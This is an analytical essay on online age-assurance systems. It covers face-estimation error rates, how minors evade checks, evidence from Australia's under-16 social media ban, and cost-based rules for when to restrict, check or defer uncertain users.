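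An account's history is harder to fake than a selfie, so it could reveal some of the minors who fool a face check. If stubble lets 20.8% of otherwise detected minors pass the face check, and the account detector later flags 70% of those (an invented figure), only 6.2% remain undetected. This assumes the accounts have enough history to judge. Sarridis and colleagues leave open whether the errors they found would persist in a system that combines signals.

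### What hardening costs adults

Most defences against evasion also affect people who aren't evading anything. Real stubble is good evidence that someone is an adult, and training a model to ignore stubble removes that evidence for every young man with a beard. Rejecting everyone who wears make-up or glasses would be even worse. A research roadmap, *Facial Age Estimation* (2025), notes that these are very often just lifestyle choices.

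A service could instead raise its threshold to allow for disguise. In the invented group from earlier, estimates are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 4 years, so 2.3% of 17-year-olds pass a threshold of 25. In the study by Sarridis and colleagues, crude stubble added an average of 2.9 years to children's estimated ages. If it did the same for the 17-year-olds, 10% would pass. Raising the threshold to 28 would bring that share back to about 2%, but 31% of 30-year-olds would then need further proof, up from 11%, even if few minors used the disguise.

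Strict liveness checks can also reject many adults for each minor they stop. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 minors on the imaginary service each try once to pass with a fake image. At the rates in the 2025 test, Paravision's system would let 85 of them through and reject 4,500 of the 900,000 adults. The unnamed active system would stop all 5,000 attempts but reject 54,000 adults, or about 580 more adults for each additional minor stopped. Many of those adults would get through on a second try, so the harm is smaller than that of a lasting restriction. Still, the stricter system is hard to justify unless attacks are much more common. Paravision's figures also show that a better product can sometimes improve both rates at once, as better age estimators do.

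In the earlier US test, error rates differed significantly between phones, both for stopping attacks and for accepting genuine users, so some adults may fail the check because of the phone they own.

Lavermicocca and colleagues tested checks that infer age from an email address. All three providers that offered this method correctly rejected throwaway addresses, but they also rejected the researchers' own personal accounts. Another provider prevents account sharing by rescanning the user's face and comparing it with an earlier scan. This could also stop a minor from using an account that an older friend has verified, but it apparently requires the provider to keep adults' facial data.

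## What happened when platforms enforced age rules

After Australia banned under-16s from having social media accounts, half of the children who kept theirs told the regulator that a platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age. Few had to fool a camera-based age check.

Australia's social media ban for children took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires ten platforms (Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, X, Reddit, Twitch and Kick) to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from having accounts. Platforms that don't can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). Children and their parents face no penalty, and the law doesn't stop children from watching videos without an account.

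### The trial before the ban

Before the ban, the government funded a trial to find out whether age checks could work. KJR, a software testing firm, tried products on more than 1,000 Australians. *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (Age Check Certification Scheme, 2025) reports the results for software that estimates age, mostly from faces. It concludes that age estimation "can be done" in Australia and that the best products had a mean absolute error of 1.3 to 1.5 years.

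The results near the age limit are much less encouraging. The table gives the average for six providers with the threshold set at 16. Most of the faces belonged to school students, and each face went through many tests.

| True age | Tests | Judged to be 16 or older |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 1,438 | 25% |
| 13 | 1,245 | 38% |
| 14 | 1,329 | 59% |
| 15 | 374 | 73% |
| 16 | 770 | 86% |
| 17 | 901 | 91% |

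These averages leave out two other providers because the Age Check Certification Scheme thought their consistently poor results would skew the figures unfairly, but a platform could have bought either provider's product.

The software was probably overestimating the ages of 14- and 15-year-olds, because their pass rates and average errors both fit a bell curve centred about two years too high. Random error alone would not produce such high pass rates, since fewer than half of the 15-year-olds would pass if the estimates were right on average.

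The Age Check Certification Scheme says it is a misunderstanding to expect age estimation to enforce an exact limit, and advises a threshold of at least 19 for a limit of 16. It chose 19 because the software, with its threshold set at 16, accepted more than 95% of people aged 19 and over. That result doesn't show whom a threshold of 19 would stop. If the errors follow the bell curves that fit the table, about a third of 15-year-olds would still pass at 19, and about half of 16-year-olds would need some other proof of age.

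A platform that chose its supplier carefully could do far better than this average. In NIST's tests, the best algorithm passed no more than 5% of 15-year-olds at an age threshold of 20. Small differences in the Australian results deserve little weight, because the text and the table give different figures. The software wrongly rejected 8.5% of 16-year-olds and 2.6% of 17-year-olds according to the text, but 13.9% and 8.7% according to the table.

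The findings on differences between groups are inconsistent too. The trial's final report found no clear differences by skin tone, but the volume on age estimation reports more false positives for people with darker skin, and lower accuracy near the age limits for non-white people and for women and girls. It also reports that developers' training data include too few Indigenous people. The Guardian found lower accuracy for Indigenous and South-East Asian people. According to Biometric Update, this makes their children more likely to pass as over the limit, so the ban would protect them less.

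Some of the trial's advisers complained that it didn't test how children would get round the checks in practice. Colm Gannon, who heads the Australian arm of a missing children's charity, told Reuters that he and others had wanted to discuss this but "kept on being told that that wasn't part of the actual trial". The simplest method is to type in a false birth date, and even an accurate face estimator won't catch a child who does this if the platform doesn't use it on them.

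### Fifty accounts and no checks

After the ban took effect, KJR's testers opened 50 accounts on nine of the ten platforms, giving their age as 16 for each. None of the nine asked for proof of age, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, and all 50 accounts were still active when the report appeared. The tenth, Kick, refused to create an account without proof. Every platform turned away users who said they were under 16.

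This matters because most platforms check age in stages. They start with the age the user declares, then use software to infer age from the user's activity. Only accounts that look suspicious go on to a selfie or document check, so this last check can't catch anyone the earlier ones miss. Public debate had focused on the accuracy of face estimation, as The Next Web's *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* points out, but the problem lay earlier in the process.

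The test doesn't show how well age inference works on real children. Software testers, presumably adults, ran the accounts, so software that classified them as adults and left the accounts alone would have been correct. Meta told Reuters it was unclear whether anyone had used the accounts the way a real child under 16 would. It also said that the regulator's guidance calls for formal verification only when behaviour suggests that a user is under age or someone reports the account.

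Still, if the 50 accounts were a random sample of new accounts that claim to be 16, platforms would be asking for proof of age at sign-up from at most about 6% of them. Some of the accounts received advertisements for youth banking products, which suggests that platforms had recorded the claimed age and were using it to choose advertisements. One account on X received pornography.

Kick said it asked everyone for proof of age because it is too new to have enough data to infer ages. Older platforms have the same problem with new accounts. A company can ask for proof at sign-up, as Kick does, or let the child in and wait for evidence to accumulate. Amanda Third, an academic who advised the trial, told Reuters that platforms were always expected to remove self-declared children first and bring in age inference by mid-2026. A fairer test of age inference would have volunteers aged 13 to 15 use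 new accounts normally for some months and record when each platform challenged them.

### What children told the regulator

The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed the same group of children just before the ban and again in March and April 2026. Its report, *Early days, early insights* (2026), covers the 803 who were still under 16. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Among those who had an account before the ban, 34.7% said a platform had shut one down because of the new law.

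The survey then asked 357 children who still had an account how they had kept it. They could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Share of children |
|---|---|
| The platform hadn't asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or above | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
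| A parent helped them get round the restriction | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN | 7.4% |
| A parent reported the account but the platform left it open | 4.1% |
| They appealed and got the account back | 2.5% |

These answers are a different kind of evidence for KJR's finding. More children kept an account because a check never happened than because a check failed, though a child who had fooled a check might also prefer to say that nobody had asked. On YouTube, 48.7% of children with an account said the platform hadn't asked, compared with 28.2% on Facebook, where the most common reason was a listed age of 16 or above.

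The 18.2% whose age a check got wrong excludes children whom a check caught and who no longer have an account, so it doesn't measure how often checks miss minors. The software's real error rate could be higher or lower. One parent said a face check had judged both of their children, aged 15 and 13, to be over 16. At the trial's average rates, that would happen to about 28% of such pairs if errors were independent.

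Allowing retries lets more underage children pass an age check. Bloomberg's *Meta, TikTok Flagged for Potential Breaches of Australia Ban* (2026) describes the regulator's first compliance report, from March 2026, which found that some platforms let children repeat the same check until they passed. In the trial, 59% of 14-year-olds passed a threshold of 16. A second attempt would raise that to 83% if the errors were independent, and to somewhat less if they weren't.

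False ages were common enough to weaken Meta's defence of the 50 test accounts. About one in six of the children surveyed said their account listed an age of 16 or above. The survey covered six years of age, so if it is representative, there are about as many of these children as there are 16-year-olds in Australia. The survey results don't include the exact ages listed. But if half of these children claimed to be exactly 16, and every real 16-year-old had an account with the right age, a third of the accounts listing an age of 16 would belong to someone younger. By Elkan's formula, a platform should then ask the holders of all those accounts for proof of age if it considers missing a child more than twice as bad as troubling a 16-year-old.

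Some of these false ages may have been entered years earlier. A 10-year-old who claimed to be 13 to get past the platforms' previous age limit would be listed as 16 three years later, when they were actually 13, without having lied again.

### Fewer accounts, nearly as much use

The share of children who had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks fell only slightly, from 85.9% to 81.5%. The table compares accounts and use on the five most popular platforms.

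| Platform | Had an account, before | Had an account, after | Used it, before | Used it, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 33.2% | 23.3% | 78.0% | 73.6% |
| TikTok | 28.2% | 21.7% | 35.8% | 34.6% |
| Snapchat | 28.6% | 23.3% | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Instagram | 21.6% | 19.3% | 26.4% | 25.5% |
| Facebook | 12.4% | 11.2% | 17.3% | 17.2% |

On YouTube, far more children watched than had an account, even before the ban. The law only covers accounts, so a child who loses one but keeps watching lowers the ownership figure without changing the usage figure. On Snapchat, where use without an account is less common, account ownership and use both fell by more than chance would easily explain. On Instagram and Facebook, neither change was statistically significant.

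Among children followed from before the ban to after it, about 13% had an account before and none afterwards. Most of these, 10% of the whole group, still used a restricted platform without an account of their own, and only 3% of the group had stopped. Another 37% had an account both times, and 5% had one only after the ban.

Children who watch while logged out lose features that depend on an account, and one child said that viewing as a guest was "limited". They may also lose protections, because the platform has no account history from which to infer their age and their parents have no account to supervise. Parents also seem to know less about their children's social media use than before. Among children who had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share whose parents were unaware of it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Some parents may have assumed that the ban had worked.

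### Two university studies

In a study published in the British Medical Journal, researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 people aged 12 to 17 from before the country's social media ban for under-16s until three months after it. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, but ABC News gives the 85% figure for the whole group, including the 16- and 17-year-olds whom the ban doesn't cover. Between 15% and 19% of participants said they had used a fake account, and between 9% and 29% said they had used someone else's, depending on the platform.

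About two-thirds of the participants had faced an age check. This may be consistent with the regulator's survey, where the most common reason for keeping an account was that a platform hadn't asked about age. The Newcastle study counted typing in one's own age as a check, and this was one of the two most common kinds. A teenager who had faced a check on TikTok might also have faced none on YouTube.

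The law didn't apply to the study's older participants, so they offer a comparison. Daily use rose among those over 16, stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds. If use tends to rise with age, the ban may have held down younger teenagers' use by a little more than their own figures indicate. The regulator's published comparison leaves out 16-year-olds, so it can't separate the effect of the ban from that of growing older.

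In July 2026, after platforms had had seven months to improve, researchers from James Cook University and Deakin University surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 for a study in JAMA Pediatrics. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports that only 60 had received an age-verification request from any platform. Fifty-seven had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one.

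That means 77% had an account, far above the regulator's 42.1%, but the regulator's sample included 10-year-olds. Daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. This design is weaker than those of the other two studies because the researchers surveyed different teenagers nearly two and a half years apart, and habits might have changed in that time without any ban. A moderate change would also be easy to miss with only 136 people.

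All three studies rely on what young people say about themselves. Other data, published in August 2026, showed a fall of one percentage point in teenagers' use of TikTok, according to *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is close to the 1.2-point fall the regulator's survey found among 10- to 15-year-olds.

None of these studies measured how often platforms wrongly closed the account of someone aged 16 or over. A platform could have further reduced the number of children with accounts by requiring less evidence before closing an account, and these surveys wouldn't show how many older users wrongly lost theirs as a result.

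### Millions of removed accounts

Governments and companies have mostly reported the number of accounts removed instead. According to early claims, platforms removed a total of 4.7 million suspected under-age accounts in about a month. Australia has only about two million people aged 10 to 15, and the fall in account ownership that the regulator measured would amount to roughly 200,000 of them.

Meta (2026) says it removed more than 500,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the lead-up to the ban, but the falls in the regulator's survey would amount to about 70,000 accounts across the two platforms.

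Several things could explain the difference. The survey counted an account only if the child had used that platform in the previous four weeks, so removing an abandoned account did not affect the results. Some children had several accounts or opened new ones. Some platforms may also have removed accounts before a child answered the first survey. Some of the removed accounts may have belonged to adults. Meta says it "assessed" the accounts it removed as belonging to under-16s, but gives no figure for mistakes.

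Meta has since removed accounts faster. Its total rose from just over 750,000 at the end of June 2026 to 1,536,000 by early December, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Meta removed about three times as many accounts in those five months as in the first half of the year. This fits Third's expectation that age inference would arrive around the middle of the year, so the surveys from March and April may understate what platforms do now. But the count could also have risen because more children were opening new accounts or because Meta was misclassifying more adults.

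Meta looks for clues about birthdays and school, which could mislead it when, for example, a mother posts about her son's tenth birthday. Since November, the company has also used a signal from Apple that gives a teenager's age range if a parent has set one up on the phone. This could help with the accounts that KJR tested, because the signal is available before the user posts anything. But it depends on parents, and about one in nine of the children who kept an account said a parent had helped them keep it.

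Meta wants every app store to be required to provide such a signal. Users would then not have to prove their age to each app separately, but an error made during phone setup would affect every app that relied on the signal.

### The court cases

Australia's High Court heard two challenges to the ban on 3 and 4 November 2026. The Digital Freedom Project, a rights group in Sydney, argues that the law takes away young people's implied constitutional freedom of political communication. Reddit objects on grounds of privacy and political expression, and says it doesn't belong in the same category as the other platforms. A government lawyer told the court that the ban was a modest and justified curb on political expression. No ruling had been reported as of early December.

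The regulator is preparing to sue. It opened investigations in March, and in October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube would face action in the Federal Court. Stanciuc reported on 20 October that the regulator had not yet filed a case.

If it does, the main question will probably be what counts as "reasonable steps". Platforms can say that they followed guidance to begin with light checks, and that the law bars them from relying only on government identity documents. The regulator can reply that children kept accounts because nobody asked their age, which a company can fix without a more accurate detector. A ruling that accepted this reply would push platforms to check more people, but the trial suggests that many 15-year-olds would pass the face checks.

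### When looking younger is the advantage

Children gain by seeming older on social media, whereas adults claiming asylum may gain by seeming younger, because children receive support that adults don't. Treating a child as an adult is still the graver error in asylum claims, but deception also leads officials to accept more adults as children.

This means that stricter checks against deception mostly inconvenience adults on social media but put more children at risk in an asylum system. In the invented group from earlier, age estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 4 years. If asylum officials treated people as adults only when software estimated their age at 25 or older, they would misclassify 2.3% of 17-year-olds as adults. If they lowered the threshold to 22 because they suspected some adults of making themselves look three years younger, they would misclassify 10.6%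 of 17-year-olds, including those who had told the truth.

Keeping the threshold at 25 is also a problem, because the software would estimate that 89% of 20-year-olds are under 25. Online, a 20-year-old could show a passport, but many asylum seekers have no documents. Officials would have to use slower methods or accept that some adults would live among children.

The graver error, treating a child as older, is easier to notice in asylum cases than on platforms, because a child whom officials treat as an adult has good reason to contest the decision. That probably helps explain why the UK Home Office could count 755 such errors, although children who never managed to challenge the decision may be missing from the count. A 14-year-old whom Instagram takes for 16 has no reason to complain, so the Australian regulator had to survey children to find out how many the platforms had missed.

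## What to do when the detector is unsure

Kick asks every new user in Australia for proof of age, while most other platforms let new users in and wait for evidence. A platform could instead ask only the users whose age it is unsure about. It would then have to decide how much doubt justifies the trouble of a check.

### Adding a third choice

The threshold formula given earlier compares two choices, restricting an account and leaving it alone. C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on pattern recognition added a third, declining to decide. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out Chow's rule for the case where each kind of error carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of c. The system answers yes if the probability is above 1 − c, answers no if it is below c, and abstains in between. If c is 0.2, it abstains when the probability is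 between 20% and 80%.

In an age check, the two errors have different costs. Let C_M again be the cost of missing a minor and C_A the cost of restricting an adult. Suppose a further check, such as a passport scan, costs C_E in trouble and lost privacy and always gives the right answer. For an account with probability p of belonging to a minor, leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_M, restricting it costs (1 − p) × C_A, and checking it costs C_E. The cheapest choice is therefore to

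allow if p < C_E / C_M

restrict if p > 1 − C_E / C_A

check if p is in between

With C_M = 9, C_A = 1 and C_E = 0.3, the service should check an account when the probability that its user is a minor is between about 3% and 70%. The old threshold of 10% is within this range. At 10%, allowing and restricting each have an expected loss of 0.9, three times that of a check.

Many systems that can abstain do so when the score is close to 50%, which works poorly when one kind of error is worse than the other. A service that checked only accounts between 30% and 70% would not check an account at 20%, and its expected loss on that account would be 1.8.

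The band disappears once the burden of a check, C_E, reaches C_A × C_M / (C_A + C_M), which is 0.9 here. The service then uses a single threshold again.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. It proposes instead limiting how many cases the system may decline. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work in which the rule performed badly when the probabilities were poorly estimated. The scores need to be accurate mainly near the two edges of the band, though, because an account at 80% gets the same treatment as one at 95%. The lower edge is harder to get right, because measuring a 3% rate to within 1 percentage point takes about 1,100 accounts of known age with scores close to 3%.

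### When the further check also makes mistakes

Let m be the share of minors who pass the further check and a the share of adults who fail it. Checking an account then costs

C_E + p × m × C_M + (1 − p) × a × C_A

and the band runs from

(C_E + a × C_A) / ((1 − m) × C_M + a × C_A)

to

((1 − a) × C_A − C_E) / ((1 − a) × C_A + m × C_M)

The table keeps the same three costs and changes only the quality of the check. The last row uses the average results for face estimation in Australia's trial, with the threshold set at 16.

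| Further check | People under the limit who pass | People over the limit who fail | Scores worth checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 3% to 70% |
| Fairly good | 10% | 5% | 4% to 35% |
| Fairly good, with five independent attempts | 41% | about 0% | 6% to 15% |
| Face estimation in the trial | 59% (age 14) | 14% (age 16) | none |

Errors in the face check mostly lower the score above which a platform should restrict an account without checking it. Accounts with high scores probably belong to minors, so checking them mainly gives minors a chance to avoid the restriction. At the trial's error rates, a platform dealing with 14- and 16-year-olds would do better to decide without the face check.

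eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), the Australian regulator's first compliance report, describes at least one platform that did roughly the opposite. It wrote to users who had already said they were under 16 and offered them an age check, so that anyone who had entered the wrong age could correct it. Suppose 95% of these users really were under 16. Restricting them all would cost 0.05 per account, and putting them all through the trial's face check would cost about 5.4. eSafety says the platforms that made such offers would have known that many 14- and 15-year-olds would pass.

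Passing a weak check is also poor evidence of a user's age. At the trial's rates, a user with a 50% chance of being 14 and a 50% chance of being 16 still has a 41% chance of being 14 after passing. eSafety gives the example of Jo, a 15-year-old who passes a face check. Jo's father then reports the account, the platform offers the same face check, and Jo passes again. If Jo looks older than 15, the second pass provides almost no new evidence. In its guidance, the regulator calls for a different and stronger method then, such as a check based on a bank account or an identity document.

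Some platforms allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, although good practice is no more than five. Even five is a lot for a check that wrongly passes 10% of minors on each attempt. A platform could allow another attempt when the picture was unusable, but not when the software returned a clear result.

### Ranges of ages

An age estimate of 21 from a face doesn't show whether the person could be 17. Conformal prediction adds a range around each estimate so that the range contains the true age for a chosen share of people, such as 90%. A company takes, say, 999 people of known age whose data wasn't used to train the software, measures how far off each estimate is, and sorts these errors by size. The 900th smallest error becomes the margin. If it is 5 years, an estimate of 24 becomes a range of 19 to 29.

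The age range will contain the true age of a new person from the same population at least 90% of the time, even if the estimator is bad. A bad estimator only makes the ranges wider. The service can then admit people whose whole range is above 18, restrict those whose whole range is below it, and ask everyone else for further proof.

*A practical artificial intelligence framework for legal age estimation* (2026) tried this on scans of the collarbone, which are one way to judge whether someone without identity documents is an adult. With 90% ranges, only 1 of 38 minors had a range entirely above 18, though the sample is so small that the true rate could be as high as 14%. The same calculation works with age estimates from faces, which are more practical for websites.

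The 90% is an average over everyone. On a service where 10% of users are minors, the ranges could be right for 92% of adults but only 72% of minors and still meet the target. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) found this kind of shortfall in software that accepts passport-style photographs, rejects them or asks for a retake. The ranges of possible answers met their overall target but fell well short for photographs that broke the rules, which were the rarer class. Setting the margin separately for each class brought the average for rule-breaking photographs close to 90% on all 14 criteria.

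An age-check company could likewise set its margin using only minors, or only 17-year-olds. This would protect that group better, but more adults would have to give further proof of age. It would still guarantee nothing about a 16-year-old who draws stubble on his face, because the people used to set the margin hadn't disguised themselves that way.

### Who gets sent for further proof

Answering only when confident is called selective classification, and the share of cases the system answers is its coverage. Lowering coverage usually lowers the error rate among the answers. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested whether this holds for every group. They used five collections of photographs, X-rays and text in which models are known to learn misleading shortcuts. For example, a model reading chest X-rays can learn to recognize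 the tube that treats fluid around the lungs instead of the fluid itself, and so miss untreated patients.

As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose in all five datasets, but the groups with the lowest accuracy gained much less. In one test on pairs of sentences, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the lowest-accuracy group and from 77% to 95% for the next lowest. When the models sorted photographs of celebrities by hair colour, accuracy fell for the lowest-accuracy group. The more confident a model was about people in that group, the more often it was wrong.

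A detector that abstains when unsure withholds only its low-confidence answers. If it is confidently wrong about a group, abstaining can discard its correct low-confidence answers and keep the high-confidence errors. Similarly, if an age estimator puts a 17-year-old girl at 27, a rule that asks everyone estimated at 18 to 25 for further proof will miss the error.

Jones and colleagues separated this effect from the gaps that already existed by comparing each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same number of right and wrong answers but abstained without regard to group. The real models served the worst-off groups less well than the hypothetical ones did. Models trained to be about equally accurate for every group didn't have this problem, and abstention helped all groups. But the training required group labels, which companies often lack.

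The choice of confidence score also affects how evenly a model answers across groups. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) had three image models classify birds on land or water backgrounds, with the threshold set so that the models would answer about 80% of cases. When they measured confidence by the gap between the two leading answers, the share of cases answered in the least-answered group was 13 to 22 points below average. When they used only the strength of the leading answer, the shortfall was 4 to 6 points, but the overall error rate rose by about 2 points. On another collection of photographs, using only the leading answer's strength raised the error rate in the worst-served group by 5 to 7 points, and for one model it did no better than adding random noise to the gap score.

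No single score is fairer everywhere, so a company has to test the options on people like its own users. Sahoo and colleagues recommend evaluating coverage and errors together for each group, since a group's error rate can be low only because the model made no prediction for most of its members.

Abstention can sometimes make a system fairer. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a result that a system forced to decide every case can't always meet some fairness standards, including the equalized odds described earlier. It also warns that abstention based on confidence falls unevenly on small subgroups.

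None of these experiments involved age. In an age check, abstaining usually means asking for a document, so differences in how often the detector abstains for each group can combine with differences in how many people have documents. In the earlier invented example, a service asks 10.6% of one group's 30-year-olds and 15.9% of another's for further proof. If 5% of the first group and 15% of the second have no documents, the service shuts out 0.5% of the first group and 2.4% of the second.

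### Passing the case to a person

Human review only helps if the reviewer is likely to do better than the software. A rule based only on the software's confidence doesn't account for the reviewer's accuracy. In a method called learning to defer, developers train the system on human decisions as well as correct answers, so that it sends reviewers the cases a person is more likely to get right.

A reviewer who sees only chat messages may not be accurate enough to help. The readers in Zhang and colleagues' study correctly judged 54.8% of the borderline dialogues. If they misjudged minors and adults equally often, even a free review would be worthwhile only for accounts with scores between about 8% and 12%. At a cost of 0.3, it would never be worthwhile. A clerk who can see the applicant and ask for documents, as in India's enrolment centres, has much more evidence.

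Reviewers can also miss a child whose account contains no signs of being underage. According to eSafety, some platforms had moderators search reported accounts for signs that the owner was under 16. If the moderators found none, the platform left the account open without asking for proof of age.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) compares hiding uncertain predictions from reviewers with showing them alongside a warning. Applying UK law to decisions about loans and reoffending, Sargeant and colleagues argue that hiding predictions puts uncertain cases on a slower track, where groups with little data end up more often. They argue that this could amount to unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, even though the threshold is the same for everyone. They consider a warning legally safer but leave open whether it leads to better decisions, because people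 often follow a model's advice when it is wrong. An age-check company could test this by having moderators judge accounts of known age with and without the software's estimate.

### Comparing the fallbacks

Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts that each have an accurately scored 20% chance of belonging to a minor. The table compares four ways to treat these accounts. A check costs 0.3, passes 10% of minors and fails 10% of adults. As in the earlier appeals example, 60% of restricted adults and 25% of restricted minors appeal.

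| Treatment | Minors missed | Adults left restricted | People checked | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult version for everyone | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 180,000 |
| Teen version for everyone, no appeal | 0 | 80,000 | 0 | 80,000 |
| Teen version for everyone, with appeal | 500 | 36,800 | 53,000 | 57,200 |
| Check required from everyone | 2,000 | 8,000 | 100,000 | 56,000 |

Compulsory checks and appeals have nearly the same total, but compulsory checks miss four times as many minors, and appeals leave far more adults restricted. The best choice depends on why 32,000 adults didn't appeal. If many of them never wanted the restricted features, they have lost little, and appeals are clearly better. If they had no documents or didn't trust the company with a selfie, the table counts their loss correctly.

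When ChatGPT's age detector is unsure, it gives the user the teen version and lets adults appeal. OpenAI emails users when a new prediction moves them to that version, and their accounts stay active. Adults can prove their age with a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country, and may need both in Italy. Someone who can't take a selfie can use an ID alone. Persona, the company that runs the checks, deletes the images within seven days. Verification isn't available to every account, so some users can't avoid age prediction by verifying in advance.

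People who use ChatGPT without logging in give the detector no account history. OpenAI's policy is to choose the safer version when information is incomplete, which implies that these users should get teen protections too. But appealing that decision requires an account, so an adult would have to give up some anonymity to get the adult version.

Another fallback is a safety margin. NIST's Challenge-T puts it entirely above the age limit, while the Indian system described earlier has one on both sides. Athar and colleagues report that, with a margin of 2.9 years around 18, the software confidently misclassified 1% of minors as adults and 0.4% of adults as minors. These rates exclude people it referred to a document check, so they don't measure the whole system's errors. The researchers also chose the margin using the test photographs, which they acknowledge makes the result less reliable than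 one from new data.

### What standards and regulators ask for

The international standard for age checks, ISO/IEC 27566-1, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (December 2025), defines "fail safe" as the property of a system that "fails towards a safe age assurance result". On a pornography site, the safe result is to treat a user of uncertain age as a minor, but in a chat room for 13- to 16-year-olds, doing so could let an adult in.

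The standard also uses the term "contra indicator" for information that casts doubt on a result, such as the father's report about Jo. It defines successive validation as using several independent methods in sequence. Two face estimators trained on similar pictures would not be independent in any useful sense. ISO/IEC leave the choice of method and age limit to governments, regulators and services. A second part with guidance on implementation is due in September 2028, according to ITU's *Age assurance systems*, so companies will have to work out many of the practical details themselves until then.

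Australia's more specific guidance says platforms can't rely on declared age alone. They should use several methods in layers, offer a review to people they misjudge and make it easy to report an under-age account. eSafety found that reporting was often hard. In one example, a mother gave a platform her 14-year-old's name, username and date of birth, and the platform told her to supply a lawyer's letter. Better platforms ran an age check when they received a report, without assuming the report was true.

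The Australian rules also limit the use of government ID as a last resort. According to eSafety's *New regulatory guidance released to support social media industry*, platforms may offer an ID check but can't insist on one, and must always provide a reasonable alternative. This protects people without ID, but it also means a platform may have to settle some of its hardest cases with a weaker method.

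Biometric Update's *Australia clarifies online age check expectations with regulatory guidance* reports that Australia's guidance covers safety margins for age estimates. The guidance sets no required accuracy, according to the Australian Government's *Press conference Sydney*. Biometric Update's *Accuracy minimums for age checks could bring Big Social in line* reports that the trade association for age-check providers wants regulators to set minimum accuracy levels. The association's members would gain business from such a rule, but the earlier calculation supports it, since a weak check can be worse than none. A minimum would have to cover every stage of checking, because KJR's test accounts never reached the final checks.

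According to Lueks and colleagues, Britain's Children's Code lets a service that children are likely to use avoid the problem by treating all its users as children. Otherwise, the service must reliably distinguish children from adults. The code concerns personal data, so treating everyone as a child doesn't release a pornography site from the duty to run "highly effective" age checks.

### Documents, privacy and protection by default

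Lueks and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of Americans aged 15 to 19 have no driving licence or similar photo ID. For an age limit of 16, asking for documents therefore settles few of the doubtful cases in the United States. Other fallbacks exist, such as credit cards, but they can treat people unequally: some prove their age privately with a digital credential, others have to hand over far more data, and a few can't get in at all.

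In the three-way rule, C_E is higher for people without an identity document. It might be 0.3 for an adult who has a passport, but it could be above 0.9 for one who would first have to apply for a document, and then a check isn't worthwhile at any score. If the detector gives both adults a 20% chance of being a minor, the first can prove her age, while the second stays restricted.

Age checks can also reduce visitors' privacy after the check is over. Many sites with adult content don't require accounts. Lueks and colleagues point out that such a site must either ask for proof at every visit or recognize returning visitors, which encourages it to track them or make them register.

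They prefer parental controls and age checks that run on the user's own device. They argue that a VPN defeats strict and lenient checks alike, so it makes sense to accept a slightly less reliable check that does less damage to privacy. In Australia, however, only 7.4% of the children who kept an account said they had used a VPN. If few children use one, a stricter check would stop more children than a lenient one. But most of the other children had never faced a check they needed to evade, and VPN use could rise if platforms started checking everyone.

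The best argument for protecting children by default is that wrongly restricted adults, unlike missed minors, have a reason to correct the mistake. This argument is much stronger when the restricted version is mild. Suppose restricting an adult counts as a loss of 0.2 instead of 1, because the chatbot still answers nearly everything. A compulsory check, which counts as a loss of 0.3, is then never worthwhile, and the service should restrict every account with more than about a 2% chance of belonging to a minor. If the restriction is a complete block, with a loss of 3 for an adult, the service should check accounts with a chance between 3% and 90%. A company that wants to ask fewer adults for documents can therefore start by making its teen version less restrictive.

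### Matching the response to the evidence

The table applies the two-way formula separately to four responses to a user who may be a minor in distress. The ratios are invented.

| Response | Harm of wrongly omitting it, relative to wrongly using it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive wording and a hotline number | 99 to 1 | 1% |
| No romantic roleplay | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| Alert to a parent | 3 to 1 | 25% |
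| Call to the police | 1 to 1 | 50% |

An adult who gets a gentler answer than she needed loses almost nothing. But a mistaken alert may reveal something private about a teenager to a parent who reacts badly, and the teenager may stop confiding in anyone. A police visit can make a crisis worse, or frighten someone who was writing fiction.

Each decision also depends on a different probability. The decision about romantic roleplay depends only on age, while an alert is justified only if the user is both a minor and in danger. If there is a 70% chance that the user is a minor and an independent 40% chance that they are in danger, the chance of both is 28%, just enough for an alert under these ratios. Police can also help adults, so the decision to call them depends only on the 40% chance of danger, which is below the threshold. Someone who thinks a missed emergency is far worse than a mistaken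 police visit would set that threshold much lower.

Mild responses can also produce better evidence. If the chatbot responds to a worrying message with concern and asks what is going on, the user's answer may show whether the danger is real before anyone has to decide whether to send an alert.

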